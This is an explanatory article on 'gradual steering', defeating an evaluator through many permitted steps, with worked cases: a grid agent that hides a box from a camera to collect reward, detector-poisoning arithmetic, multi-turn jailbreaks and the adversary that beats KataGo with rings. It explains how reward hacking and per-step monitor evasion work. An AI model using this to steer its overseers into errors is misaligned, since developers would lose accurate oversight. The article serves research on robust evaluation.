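# Gradual steering of an environment into states where an evaluator is wrong

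## What gradual steering is, and how it differs from a single misleading input

Gradual steering is a way of defeating an evaluator by changing the situation it has to judge, one permitted step at a time, until its judgement is badly wrong. An evaluator is anything that judges how well things are going. In a Go program, it is the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a board position. In chatbot training, it is often a reward model, a network trained on human ratings to score answers. Safety monitors that flag dangerous actions and people who rate an AI system's work are also evaluators.

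The better-known way to fool such an evaluator is to alter a single input. For example, someone changes a few pixels in a photograph of a stop sign, too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labels the sign as something else. Gradual steering requires no such alteration. The Go player makes only legal moves, and the chatbot user sends only messages that would pass on their own, but together the moves or messages lead to a situation in which the evaluator is unreliable.

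### States, actions and the error region

Most of the precise terms for describing gradual steering come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next, such as the position of every stone on a Go board or, in a dialogue, the whole conversation so far. An action is whatever the agent does in that state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and a policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. The agent often sees only part of the state, called its observation.

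Two surveys of attacks on such agents, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the same definition of what the agent is after. It maximises the expected return, a sum of rewards in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

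$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is the expected return from starting in $s$ and following a given policy. A value network approximates this function, so it is wrong when its output $\hat V(s)$ differs from the true value. For a human rater, "wrong" is less precisely defined, and $V(s)$ has to stand for something like the rating the person would give if they understood everything that had happened.

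The error region is the set of states where the evaluator is badly wrong:

$$E = \{\, s : |\hat V(s) - V(s)| > \kappa \,\}$$

The size of the region depends on the chosen tolerance $\kappa$. Nearly every learned evaluator has such a region, so the important question for steering is whether anyone can reach it from an ordinary starting state by ordinary means.

### Two different search problems

For a single input, Schott and colleagues write the attacker's problem like this. Given an input $x$ and a network $f$, find an altered input $x'$ that changes the output as much as possible while staying close to the original:

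$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x), f(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The budget keeps the change hard to notice and more or less guarantees that the right answer stays the same. A stop sign with imperceptible noise is still a stop sign, so any large change in the output must be a mistake.

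Gradual steering is a search over sequences. Write $A(s)$ for the actions the environment permits in state $s$, and $P$ for the rule that produces the next state. The problem is then to

$$\text{find } a_0, \dots, a_{T-1} \;\text{ with }\; a_t \in A(s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \quad s_T \in E$$

Gradual steering is limited only by what the environment allows. No $\epsilon$ bounds the total change, so the last state may look nothing like the first. If a per-step monitor scores each step alone and raises an alarm when a score passes a threshold $\theta$, the attacker must also keep every step's score below $\theta$. In a Go game nobody watches for odd moves, so the attacker's moves only have to be legal.

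Dropping the budget makes the failure harder to study. The world has changed by step $T$, so the right answer has probably changed too, and a different verdict is not by itself evidence that the evaluator is wrong. Showing an error requires an independent way to estimate $V(s_T)$. Games provide one when somebody wins, but an open-ended conversation or a long piece of office work usually doesn't.

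When the environment is partly random, or another player also moves, no fixed list of actions is guaranteed to reach the error region $E$, so the attacker looks for a policy instead. Schott and colleagues give a formula that fits this case, where the attacker picks the policy that maximises a long-term reward it has designed (their example is a vehicle crash). If that reward is 1 on first entering $E$ and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, the quantity being maximised is the probability of steering the environment into $E$.

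Research on game-playing opponents already uses the second kind of limit. *Adversarial Policies* (2019), which trained agents to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its mistakes, started from the observation that a player usually cannot edit what its opponent sees and can only act in the world they share. *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) notes that attacks in this line of work don't have to be subtle, whereas an image counts as adversarial partly because the change to it is very small.

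### A camera, two boxes and twelve moves

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, uses a toy world small enough to work through by hand. An agent moves on a 4-by-4 grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom left corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per move, with at most 50 moves in an episode. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so a camera at the right end of the bottom row points along the row towards the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in.

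The following layout fits their rules. Column numbers start from the left and row numbers from the bottom. Box A is in column 2, row 2, and box B is in column 3, row 3. The agent starts in column 3, row 4, directly above B. Only boxes block the camera's view.

An honest run takes six moves. The agent goes left and down, pushes A down to the bottom row, takes two moves to reach A's right side, and pushes it left into the hole. The camera detects this and the episode ends with a return of 1 − 0.06 = 0.94.

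Suppose the agent instead starts by moving down twice, which pushes B to the bottom row, between the camera and the hole. The agent then pushes A left to the edge of the grid, walks round above it in two moves, and pushes it down into the hole. The score after six moves is again 0.94, but B blocks the camera's view of the hole, so the episode continues. The agent takes four moves to reach B's right side and two more to push B into the hole. The return is 2 − 0.12 = 1.88, twice the honest score. The designers' private scoring rule gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box, so the run scores 0 under that rule.

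No single move in the second run is misleading by itself. Pushing a box onto the bottom row earns −0.01, like any other move that doesn't score. Pushing a box into the hole earns 0.99 after the move penalty, just as it does in the honest run. Every move in both runs earns one of these two rewards, so an alarm that checks the reward for each move has no threshold that would distinguish the runs. One could write an alarm for a box in front of the camera, but only after thinking of the trick. The running total does reveal the trick, because no honest run can score above 1, but only on move twelve, when the second box is already in the hole.

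Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. It is multi-step when it requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. Blocking the camera earns nothing without the second box, which is out of reach until the camera is blocked.

Gradual steering doesn't require anyone to plan it. The agent in the study learned by value iteration, which works backwards from rewards. The state one move before a scoring push becomes valuable, then the state before that, and so on. With a long enough horizon, the reward for the second box raises the value of the first moves, and the route via the camera has a higher value than the alternatives. The agents trained over long horizons did learn to block the camera.

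### The enchanting attack, halfway between the two

Gradual steering and misleading inputs can occur in the same attack. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) described an "enchanting attack", which aims to lure an Atari-playing agent to a state the attacker chooses. They called it the first attack on such agents to use planning. The judgement it targets is the agent's own ranking of its possible moves.

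The attacker first assumes it has full control of the agent and works out which actions would lead to the target. To do this, the team trained a video prediction model that predicts the screen that would result from the current screen and a list of future actions. A search procedure samples 2,000 action sequences, ranks them by how close the predicted final screen is to the target screen, keeps the best 400, and samples new sequences similar to those.

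The attacker doesn't control the agent directly, so it adds a small perturbation to the current screen, chosen to make the agent's network pick the first action of the plan. The cap on the perturbation was 0.007 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image. After the agent acts, the attacker makes a new plan from the new screen, in case the last step failed.

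The team tested agents trained with two then-standard algorithms, DQN and A3C, on five games. For targets up to 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Qbert. It did worse on Seaquest and ChopperCommand, and Lin and colleagues attributed this to the games' many randomly moving enemies, which made the video predictions less accurate. To avoid picking targets by hand, the team generated each one by playing random actions from the starting point and saving the state the game ended up in. This guaranteed that every target was reachable, so the success rates measure how well the attacker could steer an agent to reachable states, and are weak evidence of how easily it could steer one into a disastrous state.

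In terms of the two problems, the change to each frame stays within a budget $\epsilon$, exactly as in a doctored photograph, but the goal is a state many steps later, which the game reaches through legal moves that the victim makes itself. The same paper also shows how much timing matters. In Pong, a perturbation has no effect on the score while the ball is far from the paddle, but the same kind of perturbation just before the ball arrives makes the victim lose the point. A second attack, which chooses when to perturb, did as much damage by altering a quarter of the frames as an earlier method did by altering all of them.

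This mixed form is still in use. *RAT* (2024) also aimed to induce chosen behaviours, in tasks such as opening drawers and locking doors, and again capped each change to the observation. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their surroundings. It limits every frame's perturbation to $\epsilon$ and minimises the reward summed over the rest of the episode. Such agents carry a memory from frame to frame, and attacks that optimise one frame at a time struggle to build up an effect over a long horizon. *BadWAM* (2026) found a similar build-up in the behaviour of attacked robots, which began with a plausible strategy and then drifted away from the task. Failed runs had accumulated much larger shifts in their actions than successful ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that perturbations in reinforcement learning,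 unlike those in classification, compound along the trajectory.

### Who steers, and what moves

The cases so far differ in who does the steering. It can be an opponent trying to beat a finished system. It can be the policy in training, as with the camera, where the reward alone produces the result without anyone intending it. Or it can be a user, as in a multi-turn jailbreak, where a conversation leads a model over several turns to an answer it would refuse to give if asked directly. This matters for defence because a developer can change what a policy in training gains from steering, but not what an opponent or a user gains.

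These cases also differ in whether the world or the evaluator's input changes first. In Go, the world changes, and the value network receives an accurate picture of a position it misjudges. In the enchanting attack, the evaluator's inputs change first and the world changes as a result. Schott and colleagues distinguish the two by noting that a false observation affects the future only if it changes what the agent does, while a change to how the world responds, even at a single step, affects everything afterwards. The camera example has elements of both, since the agent rearranges the world to cut off an input.

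The remaining possibility is that the baseline, the evaluator's own record of what is normal, moves. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyzes this for a simple detector of suspicious data. The detector keeps a running average of the points it has accepted and treats a new point as normal if it lies within some radius of that average. Suppose an attacker wants it to accept a point three radii away. If the attacker sends that point directly, the detector flags it. So the attacker first sends a point at the edge of the normal zone, on the side facing the target. The detector accepts it, and the average shifts slightly toward the target. The attacker then sends the next point to the edge of the shifted zone.

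If the detector averages over a fixed window of $n$ points, then after $i$ attack points the average has moved $i/n$ radii. With a window of 100, it takes 200 points to move the average two radii, and by then the target is on the edge of normal. A detector that averages over all past points is harder to shift, because each new point counts for less. The shift is at most $\ln(1 + i/n)$ radii, so the same two radii take at least 639 points. For a shift of five radii, the numbers are 500 and at least 14,742. However, this detector is also slower to follow legitimate changes in the data, which is the reason for updating it.

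These figures assume that the attacker supplies all the data. If the attacker controls only a fraction $\nu$ of it, and the detector keeps accepting all honest data wherever the average drifts, the expected shift with a fixed window never exceeds $\nu/(1-\nu)$ radii, however long the attack lasts. When the attacker controls 10% of the data, this limit is about 0.11 radii. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed that attackers could also substantially raise their chances of evading a more realistic detector, used for backbone internet traffic, by tampering with the data from which it learned what was normal.

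The moving baseline differs in that the target point stays fixed. The detector judges the point correctly at first, but its error region then grows until it includes the point.

| Case | Who steers | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Go program that loses to a weaker opponent | the opponent | the world |
| Camera and boxes (Farquhar and colleagues) | the policy in training | the world, and through it the camera's view |
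| Multi-turn jailbreak | the user | the world, here the conversation so far |
| Enchanting attack (Lin and colleagues) | an outside attacker | the evaluator's inputs, then the world |
| Dragged detector (Kloft and Laskov) | an attacker who sends data | the baseline |

### Slow in the world, sudden to the evaluator

"Gradual" describes the steps in the world, and the evaluator's error need not grow gradually too. In the camera example, the boxes' score under the reward the agent receives matches their score under the designers' private rule for eleven moves. On the twelfth, the first score rises by 1 and the second falls by 1, so the gap jumps from 0 to 2. The number of moves left before the failure had been falling steadily, but the score didn't reflect this, so anyone watching only the evaluator's output would have seen a normal run and then a large error.

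A warning can also come too late. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) fed simulated walking robots velocity readings with a steadily growing error and tested several detectors that looked for surprises in the incoming data. Below a certain rate of drift, no detector distinguished the error from normal variation. At one faster rate, a one-legged robot fell after 25 steps on average and no detector fired, because detection required about 50 steps of data. Two sturdier robots showed no such effect, and the one-legged robot fell about half the time even with almost no drift.

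### Four responses

One approach is to repair the evaluator by training it on the states where it fails, until the error region is too small or too remote to reach. Another is to change the incentives so that a policy in training gains nothing by setting up a later mistake, which is the aim of the MONA training method. A third is to monitor the whole sequence of steps and raise an alarm when many weak signs add up. The last is to accept that some steering will go unnoticed and limit how far it can get, just as a cap on an attacker's share of the data limits how far the average can move.

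## The case that steering is a separate failure: opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

The best case for treating gradual steering as a separate failure comes from experiments in which researchers trained opponents against finished game-playing programs. One could object that a thorough enough search for misleading inputs should find the state that steering ends in, since it is an input like any other. But such a search usually starts from a collection of existing inputs, and an opponent can spend a hundred moves building a position unlike any of them. Whether the opponent gets there depends on how the program replies along the way, and a collection of positions contains no information about those replies.

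### Losing to a robot on the floor

The method dates from 2019, when a Berkeley team tried it on simulated robots in *Adversarial Policies*. The victims were players of four two-robot games that other researchers had already trained by self-play, which here means practice against older versions of their opponents. The team froze each victim so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new opponent against it.

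Freezing the victim simplifies the attacker's problem. If the victim picks its action $a_v$ by a fixed rule $\pi_v$, the opponent can treat it as part of the environment:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{a_v} \pi_v(a_v \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, a_v)$$

Here $T$ stands for the rules and physics of the game, and $P$ is the rule from the previous section that produces the next state. The victim's behavior is built into $P$, so learning to beat the victim becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Assuming a fixed victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then freeze it.

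The opponent could observe the victim's actions but not its weights, and it received a reward only at the end of each match. It trained for 20 million timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million that the victims had trained for.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner must get past a humanoid blocker to cross a finish line. An ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47% of matches. The trained adversary stopped it in 86% without ever standing up. The adversary collapsed into a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched.

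To test whether the runner lost because it saw the heap, the team replaced the blocker's real position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. This change raised an ordinary blocker's win rate from 47% to 78%, but against the adversary the runner now won 99% of the time. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, even though those observations were accurate.

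Strangeness alone doesn't seem to explain why the runner loses to the adversary. The team tested a blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all, and each won less than 1% of matches. Yet random movement made the internal activity of the runner's network almost as unlikely, compared with normal play, as the adversary did. In the penalty-shootout game, the same two baselines won 30% to 50% of the time, so strangeness alone may have accounted for part of the effect there.

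The attack did not always work. In humanoid sumo a robot that falls loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its matches while trying to tackle it, but against the two other victims the kneeling adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack also did poorly in sumo between four-legged robots, where the opponent controls fewer of the numbers in the victim's observation (15 instead of 24). Retraining the runner against the adversary that lies in a heap cut that adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New adversaries then beat the retrained runners at least as often as the first had beaten the original, though they won by lying flat and tripping the runners.

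These experiments show that ordinary actions can have the same effect as a doctored input. They are weaker evidence about gradual steering, because a robot on the floor needs no long set-up and its posture may mislead the runner again at every moment.

### How KataGo picks a move

In Go, the set-up can take most of a game. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) applied the method to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them.

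KataGo's neural network has two outputs that matter for play, both trained on games KataGo plays against a copy of itself. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and it learns to predict the moves that KataGo's search prefers. The value output estimates the chance of winning, and it learns to predict who will win those games.

During a game the program also looks ahead, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It keeps a tree of the positions it has examined so far. To extend the tree, it starts from the current position $x$ and repeatedly follows the move $c$ with the highest score

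$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

until it comes to a position it has not examined. The network evaluates that position, the program adds it to the tree, and the process starts again. In the formula, $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over all examined positions that follow $c$, $\pi(c)$ is the policy output's probability for the move, and $S$ counts the examined positions from a given point onward. The second term favours moves that look promising but have had little attention, and the constant $\alpha$ sets its weight. At the opponent's turns the procedure does the reverse and follows the move that looks worst for KataGo. When the search ends, KataGo normally plays the move it has explored most.

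Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined per move. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimated that it is stronger than any human with about 128 visits or more.

Search corrects many of the network's mistakes, but $\bar V(c)$ is still an average of the network's own outputs. Accurate values elsewhere in the tree can offset an error at one position, but if the network is wrong about nearly all the positions that can follow, the average stays wrong until the search reaches positions where the damage has already happened.

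### Training against a frozen copy

The adversary used the same kind of network and search as KataGo, except that its search used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. On the adversary's own turns, the search looked for the best move as usual. An ordinary search avoids moves that a good reply would punish, but this one could choose them when it predicted that KataGo would miss the reply. The attackers needed to run KataGo's network on positions of their choice, but they did not look at its weights.

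The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in KataGo's. It started from random weights, so at first it lost practically every game. It could still learn from the losses because KataGo's training method also trains a network to make other predictions, such as who will own each point at the end. The team trained the adversary on a curriculum of opponents, starting with early, weak versions of KataGo and moving to the next version once the adversary won more than half its games. When the adversary could beat the strongest version playing without search, the team turned on KataGo's search and increased it in stages, up to 131,072 visits.

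The first adversary exploited the end of the game, which comes when both players pass. It scattered a few stones through KataGo's territory and got KataGo to pass while they were still there. Under the rules used for computer Go, a region with stones of both colours counts for neither player, so the adversary won on points. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo.

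Many Go players saw this as a dispute about scoring, because two humans would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, objected that the adversary still lost "based on realistic judgments". Wang and colleagues replied that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had configured it to play by them, with its options for human-style scoring off. That makes the contest fair, but a win that depends on the scoring rules is still weak evidence about Go programs in general.

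The team then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while a useful move remained. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. When the team repeated the attack against this version, training produced a different strategy, which wins by capturing stones and doesn't depend on how the game is scored.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary plays white against KataGo, which uses 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opens badly. Before move 10, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human playing black would also be far ahead.

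At move 20 white starts a small square group in one quarter of the board that looks beyond rescue. Elsewhere white plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to black. Black surrounds the group until the black stones join into a ring with the white stones inside. From move 74 white spends more than a hundred moves surrounding the ring, using the inner group to help. Black leaves many of these moves unanswered. The team suspected this was because black was already so strong there.

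Until white's move 189, black could have saved the ring with one straightforward move and won by a huge margin. Someone who had played Go for a few months might have found that move. Black played elsewhere, and after move 189 the ring could no longer be saved.

Every move in this game was legal and visible to both sides. Anyone who scored white's moves one at a time would have correctly concluded that white was a weak player.

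KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed a likely reason why it misjudges rings. Networks of this type pass information across the board step by step between neighbouring points. This works well along an ordinary chain of stones, where information about a liberty at one end reaches the other. In a ring, the same information can go all the way round and arrive again. Wu hypothesises that the network cannot detect that it has already counted this liberty, so it counts it repeatedly and rates the group as very safe.

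In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu described how he looked for the cause. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, so he could edit a position and see which groups the network predicted would survive. He added and removed liberties, made and broke connections, and varied the surrounded group. Across many positions, the large error appeared when an edit closed the loop, but not when he made the other changes. He called the detailed explanation unproven. The edits are good evidence that the closed loop triggers the error, but less direct evidence for the double counting.

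The adversary found rings only after long training. At about 220 million training steps, it was trapping large groups of various shapes and almost never beat KataGo with 4,096 visits. Rings became its main method at around 270 million steps. It also had to make the trap deeper to beat opponents that searched more. Wang's team counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the game to the earliest possible capture. The average was 8.4 moves in 25 of the adversary's wins over KataGo with 10 million visits, compared with 6.4 in games where KataGo searched less.

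### How often it worked

The adversary used 600 visits per move in the following matches. "Patched" is the version that cannot pass early.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | no search | 1,048 | 1,048 (100%) |
| Unpatched | no search | 1,000 | 1,000 (100%) |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 1,007 (95.7%) |
| Unpatched | 4,096 | 1,000 | 973 (97.3%) |
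| Unpatched | 1 million | 50 | 41 (82%) |
| Unpatched | 10 million | 50 | 36 (72%) |

The last two rows are based on few games. With 36 wins in 50, the true rate could easily be below 60% or above 80%. The team also had to run many search threads at once to finish these games in reasonable time, and this tends to weaken KataGo somewhat for a given number of visits. Even so, KataGo is far beyond human strength with far fewer than 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer.

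Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 2,223 days on one V100 graphics card. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo's own training took at least 15,881 such days, so the adversary used at most about 14% as much computing. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% as much, won 94% of its games against the patched program with 4,096 visits. The adversary needed a much larger share than the robots did, but the share is still small enough to rule out that it won by training more than KataGo and becoming better at Go. Its games against people rule this out more directly.

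In the ten losses to KataGo that the team's Go expert examined, the adversary had also built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke through the encirclement, usually with moves that would have made sense anyway for a player finishing a won game. The adversary thus led KataGo into a ring reliably, and most of its failures came afterwards.

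### Why amateurs win

A Go novice on the team beat the ring-building adversary by 36.5 points as black and 65.5 points as white. The team also put the adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, which is beginner level.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the adversary. This is surprising because one would expect strength in Go to be roughly transitive, at least near the top. The adversary gives up most of the board to capture the ring, which works only if the opponent fails to defend it. A person sees the danger and defends the ring. The adversary hasn't learned how to respond, because it trained only on games against KataGo and chose its moves by computing how KataGo would reply.

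One weakness in the comparison is that the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict moves when it played people, so it was planning against the wrong opponent. Wang and colleagues doubted that a better model of humans would have helped much, because the attack didn't even carry over to every version of KataGo. It worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training but not on a very early one. An earlier form of the attack also did poorly against the very early version. The team's expert thought this was because that version played many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group, not because it judged the positions any better.

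A human could also use the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help, winning 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot head starts of three, five and nine stones. A professional with a nine-stone head start would be practically certain to beat any human or machine.

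Pelrine also beat KataGo when it used 100,000 visits per move. He had placed the inner group by move 36. By move 95, he had arranged the board so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring, and KataGo did so. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210, when none of those stones could escape. This is a very pure case of gradual steering, because KataGo took a decisive step towards the error region by playing the correct move in that position.

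### What the two value networks estimated

Wang and colleagues recorded both networks' estimates of their winning chances at every turn of these games. KataGo's estimate was typically above 99% for most of a game it went on to lose. It then collapsed, often just one move before the capture, so a monitor that relied on this estimate alone would often have had very little warning. The adversary's estimate of its own chances changed much more gradually and was less confident.

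In the games the adversary won, KataGo's predictions of the result were on average worse than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the normal level only 40 to 50 moves from the end. That figure overstates how much warning KataGo had, because the patched version has to keep playing after the game is decided. The example above went on for another 109 moves after the ring was lost. Some collapses were also erratic. In one randomly chosen game, KataGo's estimate swung wildly between moves 248 and 272, during a fight in which both sides kept recapturing the same point, before it settled on defeat.

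How wrong the 99% estimate was depends on how the rest of the game is assumed to be played. With perfect play on both sides, KataGo could still have won most of these games until about six to eight moves before the capture, so the estimate was wrong only for those last few moves. But $V(s)$, as defined earlier, is the expected return under the policy that will actually be followed. KataGo with 4,096 visits lost 97% of its games against this opponent, so under that definition its estimate was badly wrong from the opening on.

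The value output had learned to predict who wins when KataGo plays a copy of itself, which isn't quite what either standard measures. A copy would share the blind spot and would have been unlikely to spend a hundred moves surrounding a ring that looked safe. KataGo's 99% estimate may therefore have been reasonable for the games it trained on. The adversary's network had learned from games against KataGo, so its slower and more cautious estimate applied to the matchup actually being played.

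The earlier passing trick gives the clearest figures on this difference. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games without search. After its last move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's small network estimated the adversary's chance of winning at 98.6%, against a true rate of 98.8%. Its score predictions were typically off by about 2 points, while KataGo's were off by more than 200. A network far smaller than KataGo's could evaluate these positions almost perfectly after training on them, so they were not inherently hard to evaluate.

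### Two stones on a fixed board

Lan and colleagues had meanwhile used an older method to look for weaknesses in KataGo. They searched finished games between strong players for positions where adding one or two stones would make KataGo err. They added the stones where they made no difference to the game, such as deep inside territory that one side already owned.

To check that the stones were harmless, they used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. If $V_e$ is the examiner's estimate, $s$ the original position and $s'$ the altered one, they required

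$$|V_e(s) - V_e(s')| \le 0.1$$

and each added stone had to be worth no more than a pass. They counted an attack on a program's choice of move as successful if the program played well in $s$ but in $s'$ chose a move that threw away at least half of its winning chances (a drop of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1). A game counted as a success if it contained at least one such position. There were about 600,000 altered positions per game to consider, so they used a cheap test to discard more than 99% of them before calling on the slow examiner.

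Adding two stones made KataGo's network without search choose a losing move in 92% of games. In a smaller test on 19 games, the success rate was 100% with 25 search visits and 68% with 50. Three amateur players looked at 100 of the examples and quickly agreed in 90% of cases that the added stones were meaningless. The players recognised every bad move made by a network without search, but only 70% of those made by programs that searched.

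This is the single-input problem from the previous section, with at most two stones added. Wang and colleagues had two objections to it. First, KataGo's network takes the recent moves as input as well as the stones on the board, and the added stones come last in that move history. The history therefore includes a pointless move that KataGo would not have made. Second, anyone who can force an opponent to play a particular move has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

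Lan and colleagues' results partly support the first objection. They noticed that the programs relied heavily on the latest move, and that KataGo often played the right reply if its input also included the last real move of the game. So they averaged the network's output over two orderings of the same moves. In the 19-game test against the network without search, the attack's success rate fell from 84% to 58% with one stone and from 100% to 89% with two. The artificial history therefore explains some of the failures, but a large share remained. Lan and colleagues also said they had no systematic way to guide a program into the positions they had found.

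A search like the one Lan and colleagues used would probably have found the ring only by luck. Two stones cannot form a ring, so the search would have to start from a game that already contained most of one, and such games are rare. The examiner was KataGo, which has the same blind spot and might have confirmed the wrong estimate. Lan and colleagues gave the examiner hints about good moves to offset its mistakes, but those hints came from KataGo's own play in the unaltered position.

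A single-input test can still show the error clearly once somebody supplies a ring. Wang and colleagues took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which completed or broke the ring. The true score changed by at most one point and the best moves stayed the same, but the evaluations of many KataGo versions changed sharply.

A list of misjudged positions doesn't show whether an opponent can bring them about. Wu noticed in 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudge rings, and found the error in at least two programs besides KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It seemed unimportant because rings hardly ever came up. The attackers did not know about it when they began, and nobody knew that a player could produce rings in game after game. Wang's team also built a strange position by hand that a beginner could win, but when KataGo plays itself from there, the side that should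 win loses 40% of the time. The team knew of no way to make KataGo enter that position, and as far as anyone can tell the error does KataGo no harm. The two errors would look equally serious on a list, and only play against KataGo shows the difference.

### Since then

These experiments tested KataGo as it was in 2022 and early 2023. Wu began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, but new ring attacks still beat later versions. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that they won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits and 56% against the May 2024 version at 65,536 visits.

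Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The original adversary, still predicting its opponent's moves with KataGo's network, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but strong humans hardly ever beat these programs. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, now lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that lose to ring attacks. All of these programs use convolutional networks, which pass information between neighbouring points. The team therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which lets distant parts of the board exchange information directly, and the original attack worked on that too. This is evidence against explaining the weakness entirely by step-by-step passing between neighbours.

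KataGo is still stronger than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one with a two-stone head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most observers had expected him to lose, because KataGo had an overwhelming record against professionals at that handicap. Shin avoided fights and secured territory, and won the deciding game by 11.5 points. Pelrine had won while giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, but the two results are not directly comparable because he played an older version that had no defence against rings.

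## The case for repairing the evaluator

The most direct answer to gradual steering is to correct the evaluator. Let $R$ be the set of states that anyone can reach through permitted steps, and $E$ the error region. If $R$ and $E$ do not overlap, no sequence of permitted steps, however long, ends in a misjudged state. On this view, steering is mainly a way of finding errors. Each successful attack supplies examples of the evaluator's mistakes, and training on them should shrink $E$ until it contains no reachable states.

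The evaluator does not have to be right everywhere. An error does no harm in a state that nobody can reach, such as the hand-built Go position that KataGo misjudges but never enters. An evaluator that guides play also needs to be right only once along a route, while there is still time to turn back. In the game described in the previous section, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189, so one correct evaluation shortly before that move might have been enough. Repair also doesn't require guessing who will do the steering, because a network that evaluates rings correctly is as safe from a hostile opponent as from an accident.

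### Training as the attacker

The argument is most pressing for an overseer, meaning an evaluator that supplies the training signal for another system. A reward model is the usual example. Training changes the policy so as to raise the overseer's average score for the states it reaches, and that score has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_T)] = \mathbb{E}[V(s_T)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat V(s_T) - V(s_T)]$$

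The policy can raise the first term by doing the task better and the second by moving towards states that the overseer overrates. The training procedure rewards both equally. Every training update searches for these overrated states as a by-product, guided by the overseer's own scores, whereas an outside attacker would need a motive and the resources to search for them. An evaluator that checks a finished system once faces much less of this pressure, though some of it returns if developers respond to each failed check by adjusting the training and trying again.

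Tom Tseng and colleagues made a small repair to an evaluator while training Go adversaries for *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*. Training games were limited to 900 moves, at which point the software picked a winner from the stones on the board. One adversary learned to prolong games up to the limit by repeatedly fighting over the same points. The team worried that it would learn to stall in positions that counted as wins then but would be losses if both sides played on. They changed the rule so that such games counted as defeats for the adversary, and the share of games reaching the limit fell from 59% to 22%. When they made the penalty worse than any ordinary defeat, the share fell to zero. The repair worked because the team noticed the problem and a single rule covered every case of it. When the evaluator is a neural network, developers have no such rule to edit, so they have to correct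 it with examples and hope it generalises.

### Training KataGo on the ring

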